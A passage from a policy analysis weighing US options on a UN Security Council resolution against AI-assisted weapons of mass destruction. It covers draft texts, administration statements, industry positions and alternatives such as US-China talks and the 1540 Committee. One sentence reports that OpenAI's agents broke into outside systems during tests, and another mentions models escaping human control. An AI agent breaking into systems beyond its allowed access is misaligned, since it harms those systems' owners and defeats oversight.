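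The industry also stood to lose money if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that $600 million in annual sales was at risk, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*. Some owners of smaller businesses told the Senate that the treaty would burden them. But FAS's *Business backs the CWC* reports that the National Federation of Independent Business, the main small-business lobby, denied opposing the treaty and said it did not expect its members to be affected. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

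The rules that protected secrets, known as managed access, seem to have been necessary but not enough to win industry's trust. They let a company negotiate what inspectors see, for instance by covering equipment or switching off a screen. Sullivan and Gorka, in a later journal commentary, recommended them to the drug industry as the way forward, but the draft biological protocol had already contained nearly identical rules and the industry still distrusted it.

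The number of sites mattered more. Mahley explained that economics and corrosive ingredients confine chemical production to a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors could visit all the important ones repeatedly and an undeclared plant would look suspicious. In 2010 he called the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the biological talks because so many delegates had treated it as their model (Dando and Whitby, 2025). The trade penalty also had no counterpart in biology, so a drug company lost nothing if the protocol failed, while a visit from weapons inspectors might frighten its customers.

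Frontier AI resembles the chemical industry in its small number of large sites, but in other respects it is closer to the drug industry. No one has yet tested inspection rules at AI companies in the way Webber described, and a Council resolution would carry no trade penalty for staying out, since no state can stay out. A US-led forum that OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, proposed in July 2026 would come closer to such a penalty. It would set standards and make the technology available to the countries and companies that followed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

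Despite industry support, the United States was not a model participant in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Acronym Institute found that European countries received close to 60% of industry inspections in 1998 because Washington was late in declaring its commercial plants. Congress also tried to weaken the verification provisions as inspections began, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. American law lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other governments would remember this if Washington said that only its rivals were likely to evade a resolution on AI.

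### What the companies ask for

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December and require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He said the rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers. He also warned against using safety policy to restrict open weights, and said that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier.

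In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had already proposed a federal framework built on the state laws and a stronger CAISI. By September, the company's agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and the company said a recent jump in capabilities had led it to back some California bills it had not endorsed before. If Congress enacted that framework, the safeguards draft would impose very little extra on American frontier developers, because US law would already require what the Council ordered.

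OpenAI has asked for softer international rules. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in May the company supported a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. At the Security Council on 23 September, Altman asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

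IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a fuller account of the speech from a Chinese technology site, adds that Altman would let each government decide how to put the standards into its own law. That is hard to reconcile with a binding order that every state "shall require" tests. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that both Altman and Dario Amodei said voluntary restraint by companies was not enough. Yet neither appears to have asked for a Council resolution on developers' duties, and Amodei reportedly proposed a narrow ban without specifying its legal form. A supporter of the safeguards draft can cite the two men as evidence that leading companies accept compulsory testing, but not that they want the Security Council to impose it.

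#### Whether large firms want rules that hurt small ones

Companies that ask for regulation can benefit from it. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) notes that regulation could favour the leading labs and make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. The large labs already have testing teams, lawyers and relations with CAISI, so a new duty would cost them less than it would cost smaller firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Investors may prefer one predictable federal law to different laws in each state.

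The proposal gives this suspicion little support. A rule that exempts start-ups burdens OpenAI and a few rivals of about its size, and Altman told the Council that standards should not lock in the established companies or favour closed models over open ones. Smaller competitors would still have reason to worry about where the threshold is set. If Congress set it at the computing power of today's best models, cheaper hardware would soon bring mid-sized companies over it, and they would be buying tests from the same few auditors as the largest ones. An official can judge the suspicion better by looking at the threshold in a bill than by guessing at its backers' motives.

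The exemption also has a security price, since it would spare the small laboratories that build biological design tools.

### Two developers under the three drafts

Suppose a large Californian company earns several billion dollars a year and runs closed models on its own servers. Its newest model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The company sells in Europe and has signed the White House Accord. A second American company has 30 employees and publishes the weights of a general-purpose model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train. It has signed nothing, and its model falls below both the Californian threshold and the European one for systemic risk.

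| Duty | Drafts that impose it | Large closed-model developer | Small open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain from knowingly helping anyone obtain WMD | All three | Already borne | Already borne |
| Test each frontier model before release | Safeguards, supervised | Already borne | Unknown (new if the definition covers its model) |
| Limit abilities that give material help | Safeguards, supervised | Already borne in part; unknown if the legal threshold is stricter than its own | Unknown (new if the definition covers its model) |
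| Report test results to an international body | Supervised | New | Unknown (new if the definition covers its model) |
| Run further tests at that body's request | Supervised | New | Unknown (new if the definition covers its model) |
| Admit international inspectors | Supervised | New | Unknown (new if the definition covers its model) |

The misuse-only draft adds no new burden for either company as long as it keeps the word "knowingly". Without that word, the large company could cite its filters and its records of suspicious users in its defense. The small company cannot see what people do with its model, so its lawyers might advise it to stop publishing weights.

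Under the safeguards draft, the large company would keep running roughly the tests it runs now, but would face a federal penalty for skipping them. Its main uncertainty is the threshold at which a model counts as too helpful to someone building a weapon. The company's own framework lets it set that threshold, and a regulator might set a lower one.

The small company would have no new duty if the government defined frontier models by computing power and set the threshold near California's. If the government defined them by dangerous abilities instead, the company would have to test its model to learn whether the law applied. CAISI could reduce that cost by offering a free screening test. If the model failed, the company could not rely on server-side filters. It would have to retrain the model without the dangerous material, keep the weights private or cancel the release.

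The supervised draft would change the large company's position most. The company already sends some information to European regulators, but it has never had to admit inspectors from a body in which rival governments have a say. Inspections could expose its weights, security arrangements and unreleased research far more than any existing duty does. If the draft also applied to the small company, staff time would be a bigger burden than exposed secrets, since the company already publishes its weights. Two employees who spent a month preparing for a visit would be 7% of its workforce, and they might be the only two who knew how to run the tests.

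## What the administration rejects and what it has accepted

Since 2025 American officials have repeatedly told the United Nations that they reject global governance of AI. That policy rules out the supervised draft, which would give an international body power over American developers. It also all but rules out the safeguards draft, under which the Security Council would require Congress to regulate AI models. The officials' statements don't clearly rule out the misuse-only draft, but the United States has voted against much less demanding UN texts.

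### The American position in 2024

As recently as 2024 the United States wanted the UN to do more about AI. American diplomats drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, a non-binding text about civilian AI, which the Assembly adopted in March of that year. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made transcript of a Council debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled that 120 states had co-sponsored the resolution and all 193 members had joined the consensus.

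In December Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. According to a UN transcript, he said that misused AI could threaten the peace the Council exists to protect, and that "rules of the road" would reduce the danger. He said the United States had been leading international efforts. His examples were all voluntary measures, such as the safety promises that the government had obtained from American companies and the G7 had turned into a code of conduct.

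The Biden administration accepted that AI was a matter for the UN Security Council but had not asked it to impose any obligations, so a binding resolution would have been a large step even for Secretary of State Blinken.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the extracts in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition from the Washington think tank CNAS, the plan opens with a race for global dominance and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. In its summary of the international section, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* calls for the whole world to adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards, for a lasting alliance built on the American lead, and for measures to stop adversaries from free-riding on it. The administration is therefore not opposed to common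 standards, but it wants them to spread through the success of American products rather than through votes at the UN.

The passage on international bodies is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) quotes the administration's complaints that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas foreign to American values, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In the same passage, the administration supports cooperation among "likeminded nations".

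According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the plan calls for strong American participation in international bodies, because China may fill the space if the United States stays away. This reading is less isolationist than the later speeches would suggest. The firm thought it unclear whether the administration would propose its own standards.

None of the plan's complaints, including those about vague codes and cultural agendas, applies to a criminal ban on helping terrorists obtain a nerve agent. Steptoe's reading would even give American diplomats a reason to write such a text before someone else did. However, the Security Council is not a group of like-minded nations, since China and Russia are permanent members. The plan also proposes domestic measures in its biosecurity section, where it deals with AI and dangerous pathogens.

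### Kratsios at the Council in 2025

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the new policy to the Security Council on 24 September 2025. Earlier in the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres had said that AI must never lower the barriers to obtaining prohibited weapons, and Yoshua Bengio had listed chemical and biological weapons among the dangers of misuse. Kratsios did not respond to either remark. He agreed that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states, but he spent more of his short speech on the dangers of regulation. He argued that broad rules concentrate power, slow innovation and make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He described "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation.

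The reference to existential risk leaves the administration's position on weapons largely open. The term usually means human extinction or something close to it, and a government can think fears of that are exaggerated while still worrying about a terrorist group with sarin.

Sources differ on one word in the central sentence of Kratsios's speech. In the United Nations transcript and the UN press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he rejects efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control "in" global governance of AI. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, quotes him as rejecting centralised control "and" global governance. An official could read the first version as an objection only to central control and argue that Washington might accept looser arrangements, but the second rejects global governance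 as well. Later statements support the broader version, so an official should not rely on the narrower one.

The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for respectfully telling the UN that it would not dictate American AI policy.

### Votes against texts that bound nobody

The administration's objection extended to non-binding resolutions. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, approved two on the military use of AI over American opposition (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

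One resolution encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. It passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year before, voted no alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Its delegation said the resolution could be a first step towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

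The other resolution dealt with AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. It encouraged states to study the dangers together and called on nuclear powers to keep humans in control of any use of the weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

Both resolutions concerned what governments do with their own armed forces. The United States has military reasons to be wary of such resolutions that would not apply to one about terrorists. But when the delegation explained its vote on military AI, it objected on global governance grounds, even though the resolution's most concrete result was a three-day meeting.

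The February 2026 vote is harder to explain by military interests. The Assembly approved the 40 members of a scientific panel that assesses the effects of AI and has no regulatory power. AP reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the American mission, called the panel "a significant overreach" of what the UN is entitled and competent to do, and complained that the UN had chosen the members without enough transparency. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts.

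Washington's opposition to a panel of scientists does not necessarily mean it would oppose a binding Security Council resolution, because it has a veto in the Council. The United States has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, where it can only record its dissent, but it can block any Council draft until the wording suits it. This makes the Council a safer place for it to negotiate, though the protection ends once the Council adopts a text.

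### From New Delhi to the warning about drift

Kratsios gave the fullest account of the policy at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. He spoke before leaders there were expected to issue a statement on how to handle the technology, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He dropped the earlier qualification about central control and said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

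In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) also said that governance has to be local and that countries need not join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". An official who applied this test could object to all three drafts. The safeguards and supervised drafts would limit what Congress may decide. The misuse-only draft would hardly limit Congress, but it could be called symbolic because American law already punishes the conduct it covers. Its sponsors would have to show that it would change the law in other countries.

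Those sponsors can also cite what Kratsios said about domestic rules in the same speech, where he preferred regulating particular uses and sectors and updating existing frameworks. A ban on using AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction would regulate a particular use and update the framework that Resolution 1540 created.

In his address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump asked for the word "superintelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" in government documents, mocked predictions of catastrophe and promised not to stifle the technology's growth. He also said the government would monitor it and could use its existing law-enforcement powers when necessary, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

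The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He said the country had tested new models with the leading laboratories and had clarified which existing law-enforcement tools apply to harmful uses. He also said that American representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

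He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. The warning widens the policy because, if the worry is drift, an official can no longer approve a text just because it is harmless and must also consider what it might lead to.

The Security Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, Global Issues reports, six days before Latvia convened an open debate on technology. News coverage of that debate does not appear to include an American statement. As a permanent member, the United States would normally have spoken, so its position may have changed since September without attracting attention.

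### Cooperation that the administration still accepts

At an Atlantic Council event in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, described the limits of the policy more flexibly. He said the White House was highly sceptical of supranational governing bodies, but he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination". Nextgov reports that he named cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He did not name weapons of mass destruction, though a pathogen attack would also be a real-world harm. He added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

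The administration has accepted more international cooperation on weapons. It still supports Resolution 1540 and wants every state to enforce it. In 2025, Trump offered to lead work on using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration has also agreed to a dialogue on AI with China, its main rival.

The administration may even have accepted some Council language on terrorists' use of technology. In September 2026 the Council met to mark 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Global Issues reported that the briefers were likely to focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms for recruitment and planning. The Council had planned a presidential statement on terrorism for the meeting, but members disputed its wording on new technology. Presidential statements require the agreement of all fifteen members, so if the Council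 adopted this one with the disputed wording, the United States consented to it. That would set a precedent for the Council addressing the subject, but not for it creating a legal duty.

These positions suggest that the administration cooperates most readily when the subject is a weapon or a crime and other governments keep control of their own response, but resists when the subject is AI itself. A resolution on AI-enabled weapons would cover both weapons and AI, so the administration's response may depend on which office reviews it first.

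### Five objections, tested against the drafts

Officials tend to make several objections in one breath, but they apply to the drafts with very different force.

| Objection | Misuse-only draft | Safeguards draft | Supervised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Weak | Strong | Decisive |
| Distrust of UN bodies | Weak, unless a committee gets new work | Moderate | Decisive |
| Authoritarian influence | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
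| Speed | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Competition with China | Weak | Disputed | Strong |

#### Sovereignty

The case for sovereignty rests on accountability. If Congress passes a bad law on AI, voters can replace its members and a later Congress can repeal the law. Congress could also repeal a law that the Security Council had required, but the United States would then be in breach of the UN Charter until the Council lifted the requirement. AI is also a young technology, and a country may want to reverse its first attempts at regulating it.

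This is a strong argument against the safeguards draft, which would impose an international decision on a question Congress has not yet settled. It is weak against the misuse-only draft, because Congress would lose only the freedom to legalise private work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which nobody in Congress wants.

Critics answer that sovereignty does not protect a country from what happens outside it. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* pointed out that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic caused by a bioweapon made abroad with AI's help. This argument shows that the United States needs other governments to act, but not that a Council resolution would make them do so.

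#### Distrust of UN bodies

American officials say that the UN lacks the competence to judge AI and that its meetings start from fear. In New Delhi, Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which in his view the world failed for decades to use as a source of abundance. The comparison has a serious point, because a body whose job is to prevent accidents will probably be too cautious. It gets blamed when accidents happen but not when its caution delays medicines or cheap energy.

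That would be a good reason to vote against the supervised draft even if every inspector were honest and skilled. The misuse-only draft needs no new body. At most, it would require some extra reporting to the 1540 Committee, which Washington already supports.

The UN's own defence is of limited use to a sponsor of a binding resolution. According to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said after the speech in 2025 that the UN was not regulating AI at all. He said the new panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of UN members, would offer platforms for cooperation, while regulation stayed with "sovereign jurisdictions". That is a fair description of those two projects, but it would not describe a binding resolution, in which the Council would tell those jurisdictions what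 to do.

#### Authoritarian influence

Lovelace told the Assembly that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, because those governments wanted "controlled surveillance societies". Ukraine had a similar concern and abstained in the vote on the scientific panel because one member was a Russian specialist in AI regulation.

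Such governments could gain influence by placing their officials in a supervisory body. Any of the three drafts, even the mildest, would also give them a respectable excuse to read everything their citizens ask a chatbot, since they could say this was necessary to meet the resolution's requirement to stop people from seeking weapons through AI. The harm would be limited, because governments that want to read those conversations can already do so without the Council's permission.

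However, there is little reason to fear this kind of influence most in the Security Council. In the 2025 debate, Russia said that Western states were over-represented on the Council and might use it to protect their technological lead. Russia also said that bringing AI's effects on non-proliferation to the Council was premature at the very least, and it preferred UN forums that include every country. China also wants the UN to have a central role. If Russia kept to its position, it might block a draft resolution before the United States had to decide how to vote.

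#### Speed

The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observed that many of the UN's procedures date from the age of telegrams, while AI develops faster than diplomats can agree. American officials complain more about bureaucracy than about delay, but the observation supports their case.

A misuse-only draft would go out of date slowly because it defines only the weapons. The safeguards draft depends on definitions and tests that may be out of date within a year or two, and only the Council could correct the text. The supervised draft partly solves this problem because a standing technical body could revise the tests without returning to the Council, but that body would need the kind of authority that Washington refuses to give it.

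#### Competition with China

Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that the winner of the superintelligence race would win altogether. On that view, a rule that slows both countries equally is still bad for the country that is ahead. Kratsios said there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new governance structures.

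The misuse-only draft would not slow developers in either country. The argument against the safeguards draft is disputed, because the draft would add little to what leading American companies already do. The safeguards draft would also burden American exports, though less obviously. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them were outside the United States. The governments of those foreign users would all have to require tests from developers under their jurisdiction, and many would apply the requirement to American products.

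The administration already objects to such rules in Europe. In April 2026 Helberg told an audience in Brussels that the European Union's rules were driving American companies away. Washington welcomes in principle the advice that other countries should legislate for their own people, but it resists the resulting laws when they burden American exporters. A Council order to regulate would give those laws a legal basis that the United States had voted for, or at least failed to block.

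Klare attributes the American votes of 2025 partly to claims by technology executives that even mild international controls would hold back their work. That explanation fits 2026 less well, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the Council for common testing standards and the administration has not taken the same position.

### Is an order to pass laws a form of global governance?

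The safeguards and supervised drafts fail on sovereignty alone. For the misuse-only draft, everything turns on how an official understands the phrase "global governance".

A supporter can argue, almost entirely from Kratsios's own words, that the draft is a rule about weapons and that AI is incidental to it. Kratsios asked other governments to legislate for their people, and the draft would require them to. He reported that the United States had clarified which law-enforcement tools apply to harmful uses, and the draft relies on police and prosecutors. It creates no regulator or scheme to control the technology, and it does not tell developers how to build models. Each legislature would write its own offence, as under Resolution 1540.

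The weak point of this argument is that Kratsios said what other governments "should" do, which they are free to ignore, while the draft says what all governments, including the United States, "shall" do. Someone who believes that nations alone should decide their laws on AI can object to being required to adopt a law even if he agrees with all of it.

An opponent would first argue that modest UN measures lead to larger ones, and recent history gives the argument some support. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a mild resolution on military AI with American support. The Secretary-General then issued a report recommending a dedicated process on the subject, and the next resolution arranged the three-day meeting. The UN's work on civilian AI took a similar course. In the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology adopted in September 2024, world leaders promised a scientific panel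 and a global dialogue. Blinken praised the Compact's vision that December, and by early 2026 the UN had both the panel and a schedule of dialogues. Each step looked modest and followed from the last, so nobody had to vote for global governance.

A draft resolution covering only misuse would be a bigger first step than any of these, since it would bind every state. On this reading, the draft's harmlessness is part of the problem because it makes the draft the easiest way to set a precedent for Security Council orders on AI.

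The history of Resolution 1540 supports half of this argument, that discussion leads to more discussion. The evidence that discussion leads to control is much weaker. The 1540 Committee has long outlived its original two-year term but has acquired no new power over states, partly because permanent members can block such changes. The UN processes on AI have also produced meetings and reports, but so far no binding duty. In the Council, the United States could veto any move from discussion to control.

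The first reading therefore describes the stated policy more accurately, though the second fits the administration's votes better. An official could recommend supporting a misuse-only draft without contradicting any American statement on record, provided that the text created no new body and placed no duty on developers. Colleagues who remember that the United States voted against a panel of scientists would probably object, and the official would need to explain why it should now support a binding text.

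The exclusion of the safeguards draft may not be permanent, because it depends heavily on the fact that Congress has not required developers to test their models for weapons-related abilities. If Congress passed such a law, as OpenAI has asked, then by supporting the draft the United States would be asking other countries to catch up with American law, as it did in 2004. The objections about speed, foreign regulators and repeal would remain.

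## Other ways for Washington to reach the same end

The United States can act against AI-enabled weapons without a new Security Council resolution, so a resolution is worth only what it adds to the alternatives. It already holds a dialogue with China on AI, has offered a new way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, leads a coalition that intercepts weapons cargoes, sits on the 1540 Committee and runs its own export controls. Most of these would burden the United States less than a binding resolution, but none would create a new legal duty for every country.

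### The dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made the arrangement more formal by establishing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

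It is unclear whether that exchange happened. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date, but it gave no agenda. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet Caixin (财新网) on 24 November, still described the session as due that month. No public account of the session seems to have appeared by early December, so an official should check with the Treasury before citing it as an achievement.

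Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The agreement also concerns armed forces, so it does not address terrorists.

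#### Whether terrorists' access to AI is on the agenda

After the September summit, Bessent said future US–China talks could address the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government has clearly committed to discussing this. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent listed plans for the evaluation of advanced models before release, human control, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) summarises those plans without mentioning non-state actors.

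An account linked to China's state broadcaster proposed a different agenda, in which the United States and China would agree on what counts as a major risk, settle which incidents they must report and how quickly, and let more countries be heard (玉渊谭天, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). A shared definition of major risk could include AI help with a biological weapon, but the account's main examples are models that escape human control.

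#### What an incident channel could do

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. California has a reporting rule but there is no federal one, so even this modest channel might lead Washington to impose new duties on developers.

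The threshold would be hard to set for biology. *Trump-Xi Summit*, by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes how Anthropic tried to judge the intent behind suspicious biological research done with its models. The company considered the pathogens involved, the model's abilities, the user's country, the standing of the user's institution and any attempt to hide an identity. In one case the model supplied information because the research focused on weakening a pathogen, which can also be a step towards a vaccine. A company could reasonably be unsure whether that case counted as an incident, and it might not want Washington to pass a customer's details to Beijing.

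The channel would help least with open-weight models, whose developers cannot see misuse and so have nothing to report. The talks on testing before release matter more for these models, because a Chinese developer that found a dangerous ability could still remove it before publishing the weights.

American specialists have low expectations for US-China talks on AI. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

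### An AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The offer partly fills the gap the United States left when it rejected the inspection protocol in 2001, and a system that analysed data could spare American companies many of the site visits they feared then.

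The administration does not appear to have published a design. *The Invisible Inspectors*, from the personal newsletter Malone News, supports the idea and suggests that software could search public genetic databases for signs of engineering, read scientific papers and patents, and look for unusual patterns in orders of DNA and laboratory equipment. The software could also use air and water sensors, follow money, and model outbreaks to distinguish natural ones from attacks. These are the newsletter's suggestions, not Washington's.

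#### What followed in Geneva

The newsletter says that the State Department later described specific applications at meetings in Geneva, and that the initiative would probably be a centrepiece of the convention's 2026 review conference. That date seems to be wrong, because members at the last review conference, in December 2022, planned the next one for five years later, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*.

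That 2022 conference also created a working group to recommend measures on verification, compliance, scientific advances and national laws, according to the American government's statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. Three years later the group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sounded frustrated. Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'* reports him saying that the biggest gap in governing biological weapons was the "international situation", because delegations held strong national positions that reflected wider political disputes. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the convention's members had adopted an American system or any other form of verification.

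#### How much it would help

Verification is meant mainly to catch governments. Monitoring DNA orders might also detect a private group, but it would not affect what users can get from an AI model.

False alarms would be a serious problem because legitimate facilities far outnumber illegal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a system monitors 20,000 legitimate sites and two secret weapons laboratories. If it found both laboratories and wrongly flagged only 1% of the legitimate sites each year, 200 of its 202 alarms would be false. Somebody would still have to visit the flagged sites, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that without the host's consent.

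Governments have made this kind of mistake before. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to implicate it in making biological weapons. American officials in 1998 instead cited an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, a chemical weapon.

India has made a less ambitious proposal at the convention that is closer to the purpose of an AI resolution. According to Asianet Newsable, India wants a framework for national implementation that would cover high-risk pathogens, oversight of dual-use research, domestic reporting and training. The United States could support much of that without discussing AI models.

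### A coalition on the pattern of the Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 Spanish forces, acting on American intelligence, boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States had to let the cargo go because it had no legal authority to seize it. President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. By September its eleven founding members had agreed on a short statement of principles.

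The Proliferation Security Initiative has no treaty, headquarters or common budget. Governments join by endorsing its principles, and more than 100 have done so. Members commit to stopping shipments of WMD and related goods to or from countries and groups of concern, sharing intelligence quickly and strengthening their own laws. They can search ships that fly their flag, inspect cargo in their ports and refuse passage to suspicious aircraft. They also train together so that their customs officers, lawyers and navies know whom to contact.

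The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) does not give its members new powers at sea. To stop more ships, the United States signed separate boarding agreements with eleven countries, including Liberia and Panama, where a large share of the world's merchant fleet is registered. Under some of these agreements, American officers may board a ship if the flag state does not answer a request within a few hours.

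The results of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) are hard to judge because governments keep most interceptions secret. Even the best-known case, the 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, is doubtful evidence because American officials have disagreed about whether it was a PSI operation.

#### What an AI version would do

A navy cannot intercept downloaded model weights, so a coalition on AI would have to act before a developer releases a model or focus on the physical goods an attacker still needs.

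Members could agree to test their own developers' models using common methods and share the results relevant to weapons. They could warn one another about dangerous users, since someone an American company bans may try a French model the next day. They could also require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and press websites that host open models to remove any that prove dangerous. Some of the institutions needed for this already exist. In November 2024 the United States convened a network of government AI testing offices from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

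This route suits the administration's stated preference for working with "likeminded nations". If PSI is a guide, it would also be fast, since PSI's founders agreed on their principles in only about three months. American firms would face few surprises because Washington could refuse any standard it disliked without using a veto.

The coalition's weakness is that China would probably not join, as it has not joined PSI. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. When a reporter asked in November 2026 about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China's Foreign Ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Members could remove a Chinese model from websites in their own countries but not from Chinese websites.

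### The 1540 Committee and its 2027 review

The 1540 Committee can influence how governments understand Resolution 1540, although it cannot amend it. The Committee could add a question to each country's matrix about whether the country's criminal law covers a person who uses an AI system to seek WMD, or who knowingly supplies one for that purpose. It could include the same point in the legal help it arranges. The next comprehensive review, due before December 2027, is an obvious occasion for members to raise the subject.

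The United States could begin on its own by stating in its next national report that its weapons laws apply whatever tools an offender uses, and it could encourage allies to do the same. Such reports might gradually acquire some legal weight. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice said that interpreting a Security Council resolution may require analyzing the later practice of UN bodies and of the states affected.

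Russia has already objected to bringing new technologies into the Committee's work and could block any collective step, but individual governments could keep reporting.

Even with Russian consent, reinterpreting Resolution 1540 could achieve none of what a safeguards draft would add, because lawyers cannot plausibly read the resolution as requiring frontier models to be tested before release. Reinterpretation could still achieve much of what a misuse-only draft offers, since the resolution already covers an attacker who uses AI.

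That limit is an advantage for an administration that worries about drift towards global governance, because the Council would issue no new order on AI and American companies would have no new duties. But a government that ignored the Committee's suggestion would be no more clearly in breach than it is today.

### Export controls and domestic rules

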